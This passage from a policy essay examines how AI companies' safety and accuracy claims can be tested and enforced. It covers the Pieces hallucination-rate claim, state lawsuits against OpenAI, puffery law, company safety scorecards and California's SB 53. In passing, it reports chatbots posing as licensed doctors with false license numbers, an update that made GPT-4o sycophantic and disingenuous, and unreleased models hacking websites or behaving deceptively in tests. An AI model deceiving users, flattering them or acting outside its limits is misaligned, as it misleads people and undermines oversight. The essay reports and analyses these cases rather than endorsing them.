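An 80% catch rate is not especially pessimistic. The automatic checker in *CARE* (2026) had to flag 8–24% of all sentences to catch between 83% and 95% of known hallucinations across five collections of medical texts. Pieces' checker may have been better or worse, particularly on severe errors. The company could have measured this by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many the checker flagged.

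The calculation shows how much evidence the claim needed. Under the FTC's substantiation rule for advertisers, a company should have that evidence before it publishes. The calculation does not show that the claim was false. Pieces may have reviewed 400,000 summaries and found no errors, or it may have reviewed 5,000 and still been right about the true rate. The settlement did not decide whether the claim was true. The August announcement gives the number of summaries the software had written, but not how many anyone had checked.

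Some other evidence in that announcement is weaker than it looks. A hospital's chief medical officer cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians made to the summaries, but clinicians only edit the errors they notice, and the most dangerous errors are often plausible and easy to miss. The contractual guarantee has a similar weakness, because a hospital can only enforce it after somebody finds the errors.

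### How the rate can change while the product stays the same

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what to count. Pieces said in its defense that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries, so the company had spent several years developing its own. That is a fair point, but it also means readers can't interpret the company's rate without knowing its definitions.

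An error rate can change greatly depending on what counts as an error. In the Massachusetts study, researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, summarize 50 detailed medical notes. Fox reported that 21 of the summaries contained incorrect information and all 50 contained information that was too general. The error rate is 42% or 100%, depending on whether being too general counts as an error.

Limiting the count to "severe" errors adds a medical judgment. Abridge, another vendor of clinical AI, classifies an unsupported claim as "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would probably harm care if left uncorrected. If a summary includes an invented appendectomy, the error might not matter for a patient with a broken wrist, but it might lead a doctor to wrongly rule out appendicitis in a patient with abdominal pain. A vendor could classify all such errors as severe, or only those that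 would have changed the patient's treatment. The second rule would produce a lower rate.

The Texas agreement lists two advertised rates, a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001% and a "severe" rate of less than 1 per 100,000. These figures are equal, so a buyer couldn't tell from them whether "critical" and "severe" were two categories or two names for one.

An error rate also depends on whether it counts sentences or notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported that 1.47% of sentences in AI-generated clinical notes contained hallucinations. That is about 191 of the 12,999 sentences clinicians checked. The notes came from 450 simulated consultations, so if each of those sentences was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained a hallucination. The share is lower if some notes had several,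 but it would still be far above 1.47%.

Researchers have used other units too. *Human-Centered AI in Multidisciplinary Medical Discussions* (2025) divided the number of errors by the number of word-like pieces of text, which makes the rate look smaller still. *CuraView* (2026) allows for several errors in one sentence, so there can be more errors than faulty sentences. For hospitals, the most useful unit may be the patient. Pieces' August figures average about 14 summaries per patient, so one severe error per 100,000 summaries could affect as many as one patient in 7,200.

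The denominator also matters. Suppose a vendor has written 1 million summaries, checked 20,000 of them and found five severe errors. The rate is 1 in 4,000, but dividing by all the summaries written, including those nobody checked, would make it look like 1 in 200,000.

A rate also depends on which patients are in the sample. Pieces' software ran in settings as different as labor wards and intensive care units, and the company customized its output for each customer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software makes one severe error per 200,000 summaries on ordinary wards and one per 10,000 in intensive care. If 5% of the sampled summaries come from intensive care, the overall rate is just under 1 in 100,000, and the advertised claim holds. If 10% do, the rate is about 1.5 in 100,000, and the claim is false. Random sampling gives an accurate average for the summaries the software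 has written so far, but a hospital with many intensive care patients could have a much higher rate.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether each suspected error counts. Experts often disagree about this, as did the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. With a claim this strict, one disagreement can change the result. If reviewers check 300,000 summaries and find one severe error instead of none, the upper bound rises from 1 to about 1.6 per 100,000, and they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the original claim. If a physician then downgrades that error from "severe" to "moderate", perhaps for good medical reasons, the advertised figure is defensible again. It would help if physicians who don't work for the vendor made these decisions and wrote down the severity rules before seeing any errors.

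The disclosures Texas required cover much of this, since a buyer who knows the definition and the method can at least see which choices the vendor made. A hospital would still have to run its own tests to find out how often the software errs on its patients.

### State enforcement since 2024

Smarter Technologies announced in September 2025 that it had acquired Pieces and would build Pieces' technology into a new product, SmarterNotes. The assurance would run until 2029 unless Texas agreed to end it early.

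States have also begun to act against consumer chatbots over medical claims. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters, over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, also claimed to be licensed in the state and gave false license numbers when a reporter prompted them. These claims are much easier to test than a hallucination rate, because anyone can look up a license number.

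Dangerous medical advice is also among the allegations in lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). California filed its own suit in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

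## ChatGPT and the claim to be safe: when a general assurance becomes a factual claim

Pieces advertised a hallucination rate, which somebody could check. The lawsuits that states brought against OpenAI in 2026 mostly concern statements without numbers, such as an assurance that the company built a feature "with safety in mind". A court has to decide whether such a statement asserts a fact before it can decide whether the statement is false.

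Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026, and also named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Eight states followed on October 14, and California in November. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

### What Florida alleges

Florida's complaint relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, whose test for deception closely resembles the FTC's. According to News From The States, the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, followed by the attorney general's reply, "Not so." The table compares some of OpenAI's statements with the conduct Florida alleges.

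| What OpenAI said | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| It built its parental controls "with safety in mind" | Parents get alerts only if the family has linked its accounts, and then only in "limited situations". They can't ask to see what a child has told ChatGPT. |
| ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default (a LinkedIn post) | The free version doesn't check users' ages. Researchers who posed as teenagers got personalized plans for drug use and self-injury. |
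| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, and tested it for one week instead of months. Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Altman) | ChatGPT often gives false or dangerous information, including medical advice, and OpenAI's advertisements don't mention this. |

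OpenAI answered the October suits with a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and named parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. It added that no system can be perfect. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, in August. The statement identifies safeguards that exist, but gives no figures on how well they work and doesn't address the testing of GPT-4o.

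Florida claims direct knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but has yet to prove them. Much of the support comes from news articles, academic studies and other people's lawsuits. Some of the studies cover several chatbots, so they can't show how often ChatGPT in particular went wrong.

The dates are another difficulty for the state. The complaint links GPT-4o to five users, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. But the state cites OpenAI's safety pages from June 1, 2026, when the company's flagship model was GPT-5.5. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so a flaw in them can't explain an earlier death. To connect the statements with these cases, Florida would have to show what OpenAI told the public at the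 time, or that newer models have the same weaknesses.

The suit could succeed even if the deception charge fails, because Florida also alleges unfair practices and negligence, neither of which requires a false statement. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

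### Eight more suits

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that the states mainly allege OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it sped up safety testing. They also accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and failing to adequately disclose known risks.

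Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated their eight complaints, share the same lawyers and used long identical passages. The complaints are therefore not eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion, and their number is better evidence of political support than of what OpenAI did. The number still matters to OpenAI, because eight judges could read the same sentence differently and the company would have to comply with the strictest ruling in each state.

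The states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages. Some of their demands go far beyond correcting an advertisement and would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The suits may end without any finding about what OpenAI said, as often happens when a company settles. Meta settled similar claims over teenagers and social media in August.

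### Puffery

OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue that some of these statements are puffery, meaning they are too vague to count as factual claims. Courts mostly ask whether a statement is specific enough for evidence to disprove it. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed*, a 1997 case about grass seed, a federal appeals court held that the seller's slogan "Less is More" was puffery but "50% Less Mowing" was a factual claim, because the number of times a lawn needs mowing can be counted.

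Safety and security are harder cases, because a promise to care about them partly describes the company's attitude. In 2009 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit by shareholders of Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor that had suffered one of the largest data thefts on record. Heartland had told investors that it placed significant emphasis on maintaining a high level of security. The judge reasoned that a company can place significant emphasis on security and still be hacked.

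The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds for securities fraud after hackers used its software to break into US government agencies. In 2024, the judge treated general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery. But he let the SEC proceed over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described specific practices, including password rules and limits on who could access which systems. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds often didn't follow these practices. It dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

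A superlative can be a factual claim in some contexts. Taxi companies sued Uber over ads that included the phrase "safest ride on the road". In 2015 a federal judge in California ruled that customers could reasonably take this as a measurable comparison, because Uber had also compared its background checks with those for taxi drivers.

All three rulings on safety and security came early in their cases, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Uber and SolarWinds failed to get their cases thrown out entirely, but neither judge found the company had said anything false. The cases involved securities law and false-advertising claims between competitors, so a state judge applying consumer protection law doesn't have to follow them.

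### From "we care" to "the system detects"

These rulings suggest how a court might treat some typical AI safety statements, though the surrounding text could change the answer:

- **"We care about safety."** This is almost certainly puffery. Heartland's statement was a little more specific, and Heartland won.
- **"Built with safety in mind."** This describes how somebody designed the product. It would be false if the designers had ignored safety, but a weak safeguard doesn't prove that they did.
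- **"Industry-leading protections."** A judge could go either way. OpenAI's version is easier to check because the company added that many other AI products lack its protections, and an investigator could compare the products' features. But a product with more safeguards isn't necessarily safer, so people could still argue over who leads.
- **"We test every model for self-harm risks before release."** This is a factual claim, and test records could disprove it. A single afternoon of testing might make it literally true, so a court would have to ask how much testing a reasonable customer would expect.
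- **"The system detects signs of suicidal intent and displays a crisis line."** This is also factual, and outsiders can test it with an ordinary account. Since the sentence gives no success rate, customers might reasonably think that the system catches nearly every case. The vendor could be liable if it catches only half.

On this scale, "core to our mission" looks like one of Florida's weaker examples. The LinkedIn post about teenagers is stronger because "by default" suggests that the protection works without the family doing anything. Florida alleges that parents get alerts only after linking accounts. OpenAI could reply that the post refers to the model's own protections for younger users, which may not depend on a linked account. The court would then have to decide how an ordinary parent would understand the post, and whether those protections were switched on for the child.

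### Silence about a known weakness

A vendor can mislead people without saying anything false. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. The securities rule in that case prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. Consumer law can prohibit more, and Florida's deception charge includes simply failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers.

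Suppose a vendor writes, "When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, our chatbot suggests a crisis line." The vendor has tested this on single messages, and it is true. But the vendor knows that the behavior becomes less reliable after a few hours of conversation, a weakness OpenAI acknowledged in ChatGPT in August 2025. Parents who read only that sentence would reasonably assume that the protection lasts. The vendor could correct that assumption by adding a sentence about long conversations.

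What the vendor knew matters more for the penalty than for whether its conduct was deceptive. Under both Florida's test and the FTC's, a vendor can deceive people without meaning to, but civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation apply only if it knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

Florida cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that the company knew the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe input. The report does show this, but it also shows that OpenAI told the public. Florida can answer that parents don't read technical reports before they let a child use an app. A similar dispute is likely over the advertisements, because ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. The court may have to decide whether a notice inside the product corrects an impression that the advertisements created earlier.

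### When a principle implies a control

A statement of values can also mislead by implying that the company has done something to support it. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a pharmacy services company. The Court gave the example of a company that tells investors, "We believe our conduct is lawful," without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would expect the company to have some reasonable basis for it.

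Florida similarly accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. If the company says safety is core to its mission, a customer might infer that somebody tests each model properly and can delay a launch, but a mission statement is weak support for that inference. The argument is stronger if the company has also published a testing procedure, as OpenAI had in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed the framework's tests of GPT-4o into a week, and quotes an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process."

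Even if this is true, the tests may be the wrong evidence for the harms at the center of the case. According to the complaint itself, the preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks. A rushed evaluation of, say, whether a model could help build a biological weapon would cast doubt on OpenAI's commitment to its own procedures, but it wouldn't show how well the company had tested the model's replies to a suicidal teenager.

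### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC may be able to get the internal records that Florida's complaint lacks. It began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The investigation became public at the end of September, amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. An FTC spokesperson has since confirmed that the agency subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

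The FTC sent the subpoenas on October 14, and each is more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said they request documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these to compare what a company advertised with what its staff knew at the time. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi reported that the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them.

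Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had also warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi's reports include no response from OpenAI. The FTC hasn't announced any findings, and a subpoena shows only that the agency wants information.

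It is also unclear what kind of case the FTC could bring. Some of the incidents involved unreleased models that hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The owners of those websites may have been harmed without ever seeing an advertisement from OpenAI or Anthropic. To bring a deception case, the FTC would need a statement or omission that was likely to mislead customers, such as a company's claim that it contains its models securely during testing. Otherwise, it would have to argue that the conduct was unfair. Ferguson, who opposed restricting Rytr's review-writing tool on the basis of what users might do with it, has echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems.

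### The incentive to say less

A lawyer who read the Heartland and SolarWinds rulings might advise an AI company to delete its detailed safety page and keep the slogan. The challenge to Heartland's vague sentence failed despite a huge data theft, while SolarWinds had to keep defending the page describing its practices. Uber did something similar in 2016, when it settled lawsuits over its safety claims and renamed its "Safe Rides Fee" a "Booking Fee".

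Companies also take a legal risk when they disclose weaknesses. Besides the GPT-4 report, Florida's complaint cites a post in which OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o overly supportive and disingenuous. Outsiders need such disclosures to judge a product, but a company may publish fewer of them if they end up in lawsuits. The Texas agreement gives Pieces a similar but weaker incentive to disclose less, because the company must explain an accuracy metric only if it advertises one.

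The legal risk shouldn't stop a company from publishing a precise claim that is true and well supported. The company can write "in our March test, the classifier caught 90% of 2,000 risky conversations in English" and keep the test data. Large customers may also refuse to buy without such details. But lawsuits are expensive even for companies that win, and parents who use a free chatbot have no contract to negotiate. The incentive to be vague is therefore probably strongest in consumer products, where people have the least power to demand details.

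Mandatory disclosure would remove much of this choice. The law requires food manufacturers to list calories, so they can't avoid responsibility for a wrong count by leaving it off the label. Lawmakers could similarly require chatbot companies to publish how often their self-harm safeguards miss risky conversations on a standard test, and to report serious failures. California, New York and Illinois have started to require some disclosures from developers of the most capable models.

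A disclosure law can fail if it only requires companies to "describe their approach to safety", since they can comply by publishing another page of principles. It also has to survive a free speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because the requirement probably forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to publish a miss rate or a count of incidents would be easier to defend and would give regulators specific figures to check.

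## Scoring companies against their own commitments

In July 2023, before any state required AI developers to disclose how they manage safety, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust at the White House's request. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties and the White House set up no way to monitor them, so outsiders had to work out from public documents whether the companies had kept them.

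Several groups have since scored AI companies on safety, using percentages or grades. The scores look similar, but some measure what a company has shown it does and others measure what it promises to do, so a company can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

### Eight promises, 30 questions

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored news reports and leaks.

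The wording of the commitments made them hard to score. For example, the sentence in which companies "commit generally to" empowering trust and safety teams also covers safety research, privacy and protecting children. The researchers split it into four indicators and decided what would count for each. To get the point for protecting children, a company has to work with organizations such as Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, against child sexual abuse material. It also has to design services or release tools that make AI harder to misuse for exploitation, so paying for outside research isn't enough.

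Anyone can now check whether a company qualifies, but the criterion covers only a small part of what most people mean by protecting children. OpenAI earned the point for its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It would have qualified even if everything Florida alleges about ChatGPT and teenagers is true. Meta also earned the point, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

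Only Google and Inflection, which makes the Pi chatbot, showed that their trust and safety teams had resources or authority. OpenAI did not get the point because it had described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team, so a company's score can depend on what it calls its staff.

Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. The team also refined its criteria while scoring, which helps with awkward cases, but it had already seen some of the evidence when it made those changes.

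The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

| Commitment, in brief | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Try to make models misbehave before release (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
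| Secure model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% is partly an artifact of the scoring, because companies that don't generate audio or images automatically got all four points. Palantir, a data analysis company, also got the three points for securing model weights by default, since the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. Half of its 14 points were for promises that didn't apply to it. On the other 23 indicators it scored 30%, compared with its official 47%.

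The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership itself explains a little of the gap, because it earned companies two of the 30 points for sharing information.

### Zeros and secrets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the vendor's filters or monitoring, so the low scores for securing them look alarming. The study's summary gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. (The summary counts Palantir as a zero. With the full marks that Palantir gets in the detailed scores, the average is 23%, and ten companies are at zero.)

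A company got a zero whenever the researchers could not find a company document showing that it had kept the promise. Salesforce, for example, sells services that detect insider threats, but it had published nothing showing that it used such a program to protect its own AI systems. Anthropic lost a point because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to model weights. Both companies may well have had these safeguards. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and scored zero on all of them.

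Companies can also object that publishing the details of how they guard their weights would help an attacker, as publishing a classifier's threshold would. They also may not be free to publish what they have told a government in confidence. Wang and colleagues accept this, but say companies could probably disclose more without harming their security. Their evidence is that each of the three indicators for weight security was met by at least one company. Anthropic had disclosed an insider risk program, and OpenAI had described a service that controls who can access its weights.

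This reply is a good one when the question is whether a control exists. A thief learns very little from hearing that a company watches for insider threats, and a company that won't confirm even that is asking for a lot of trust. The reply is weaker for the evidence a skeptic would want next, such as how often the monitoring fails, because a thief would want to know that too. An auditor with confidential access could check the failure rate without publishing it.

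A point doesn't prove that a company has the control it describes, because the researchers couldn't test whether the description was true. The scores also can't show that the White House commitments changed companies' behavior, because companies may have had the same controls before they signed.

### Counting words

Counting words is a quicker but far less informative way to compare companies. Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson examined the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), responsible-AI concepts made up 0.004% of the words in technical documents from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, or one word in 25,000. The university presents the study as evidence of a gap between what companies say about responsible AI and what they do.

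The word count can't establish such a gap. "We are committed to responsible AI" would raise the count without describing any safeguard, while "The classifier detects 90% of conversations with signs of suicidal intent" describes a safeguard that somebody could test but contains no obvious responsible-AI vocabulary. The percentage also falls when a company publishes more technical material, even if the new pages are full of safety test results.

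The researchers also asked the chatbots about fairness and democratic values, and got vague answers. The university takes this as a sign that these principles weren't part of the chatbots' training. But a chatbot's answers are weak evidence of how it was trained, and a developer may deliberately train it to be noncommittal about politics. The researchers also found that none of the four companies identified on its website who is accountable for harm that its chatbot causes. This finding is more useful because anyone can check it and a company could quickly fix the omission.

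### Scoring the promises themselves

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), by researchers at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the text of the twelve frameworks published by then. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with scores from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

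Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. The Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and expected low scores from an industry that has only just begun to write such frameworks.

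Much of the difference between a good score and a bad one comes from wording. The frameworks include some promises that an outsider could check and many that leave the decision to the company:

| Subject | More precise | Vaguer |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm is too much | xAI: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Google DeepMind: "heightened risk of severe harm" |
| AI that speeds up AI research | OpenAI: a new generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Google DeepMind: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
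| When to test again | Naver: every three months, or when performance increases sixfold | Most companies: no regular schedule |
| When to stop | OpenAI: "halt further development" at a critical capability level | xAI: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

Even the precise examples leave gaps. xAI's figures cover deliberate misuse but not loss of control over an AI system, and OpenAI's promise to halt development doesn't address withdrawing a model that people already use. No framework sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard).

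Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in risk governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median is 20%. For example, G42 has a management committee for AI risk and Anthropic has an executive who oversees its framework, but most companies mention neither. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements, so AI companies wouldn't have to invent them. In risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, the best practices would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has developed good methods yet.

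The 54% probably makes the industry look slightly better than it is. Taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion sometimes selects a score that was too generous. Companies outside the leading five also wrote the best text on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company whose models are far from dangerous may find it easy to promise safeguards it doesn't expect to need.

### Silence in a framework

SaferAI's study gives a company zero for anything its framework doesn't mention, even if the company describes it elsewhere. Naver scored zero for measures to stop people from stealing its models, though one of South Korea's largest internet companies probably has some. The researchers excluded research papers and system cards because these may describe something a company did only once, whereas a framework is a promise to keep doing it.

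Companies can also fail to follow a well-written framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An early draft of the framework also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version, published the month after the model's release, omitted them.

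Meta's scores show that the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a zero on limiting access to its model weights because they had found no adequate evidence that it was doing so at the end of 2024. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for its security thresholds, citing a promise that access to a model with critical capabilities would be "strictly limited to a small number of experts". That promise applies only if Meta builds a sufficiently dangerous model.

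### Grading conduct as well as documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

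The table compares the results with those of the other two studies. The percentages measure different things, so a company that scores 80% in one column and 34% in the next didn't necessarily get worse.

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House commitments, end of 2024 | Text of safety framework, 2025 | Overall index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
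| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek got an F. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

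The wider evidence sometimes let the reviewers compare a policy with a company's conduct. For example, they found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Scoring only the policy would have missed this. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also has difficulty telling whether a company is bad at safety or only bad at disclosure.

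The grades also depend on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades for the same evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A few indicators are only loosely related to safeguards, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

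Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open-source work. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so businesses can run and modify them and add whatever safety controls they need. It argued that there is also a risk in letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on that risk.

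The objection is fair for some indicators. One is whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by training the model further, and it is very hard to stop them once anyone can download the weights. A low score on a safety benchmark may also matter less if a customer adds its own filters, although many won't. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral, which had promised a framework in Seoul, could have improved its grade this way without closing any of its models.

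### Pledges that weaken

The index's most serious finding about commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped its pledge, and it now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. SaferAI's 34% score is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the older pledge, so it doesn't describe the current policy.

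Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This goes further than the index's findings, which show that companies have given themselves more room to proceed, but not that they have decided to release a system they know is unsafe.

Companies have weakened smaller promises too. Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating research, but the next version removed the number. xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, and later wrote that it "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but note that a company might simplify its public documents while improving its internal practice. By contrast, Anthropic published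 long explanations when it dropped its pause pledge, so critics can assess its reasoning.

It is reasonable for a company to take competitors into account, because if it stops and the others continue, it may lose business and influence without making anybody safer. But when every company measures its own risk against its competitors' conduct, any company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to lower theirs. Each could then follow its framework exactly while the whole industry became less careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a coordinated pause, but only if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, and none has offered to stop first. A company can rewrite a voluntary pledge that becomes inconvenient, though it has less freedom to do so where state law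 holds it to its published framework.

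## California, New York and Illinois: when a published safety framework becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first US state law to make AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the statute, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of these rules.

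The three states mostly let the company decide what its framework promises, so the company's wording determines what the state can enforce. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

### Who has to publish what

The full set of duties applies to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies with such models have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each model and reporting serious incidents.

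The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. These laws therefore don't cover most of the safeguards discussed so far. For example, a company wouldn't normally violate SB 53 if its self-harm classifier missed half of all risky conversations, or if its software invented an operation in a hospital summary.

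The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the company then applies, and the risks of using its models internally. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A New York court could reasonably expect more from a framework, but none of the laws sets a maximum level of risk or a minimum safeguard. SaferAI gave existing frameworks a median score of 18%, which suggests how little a company might promise.

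When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card.

The main differences between the laws are in timing and checking. The last column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
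|---|---|---|---|
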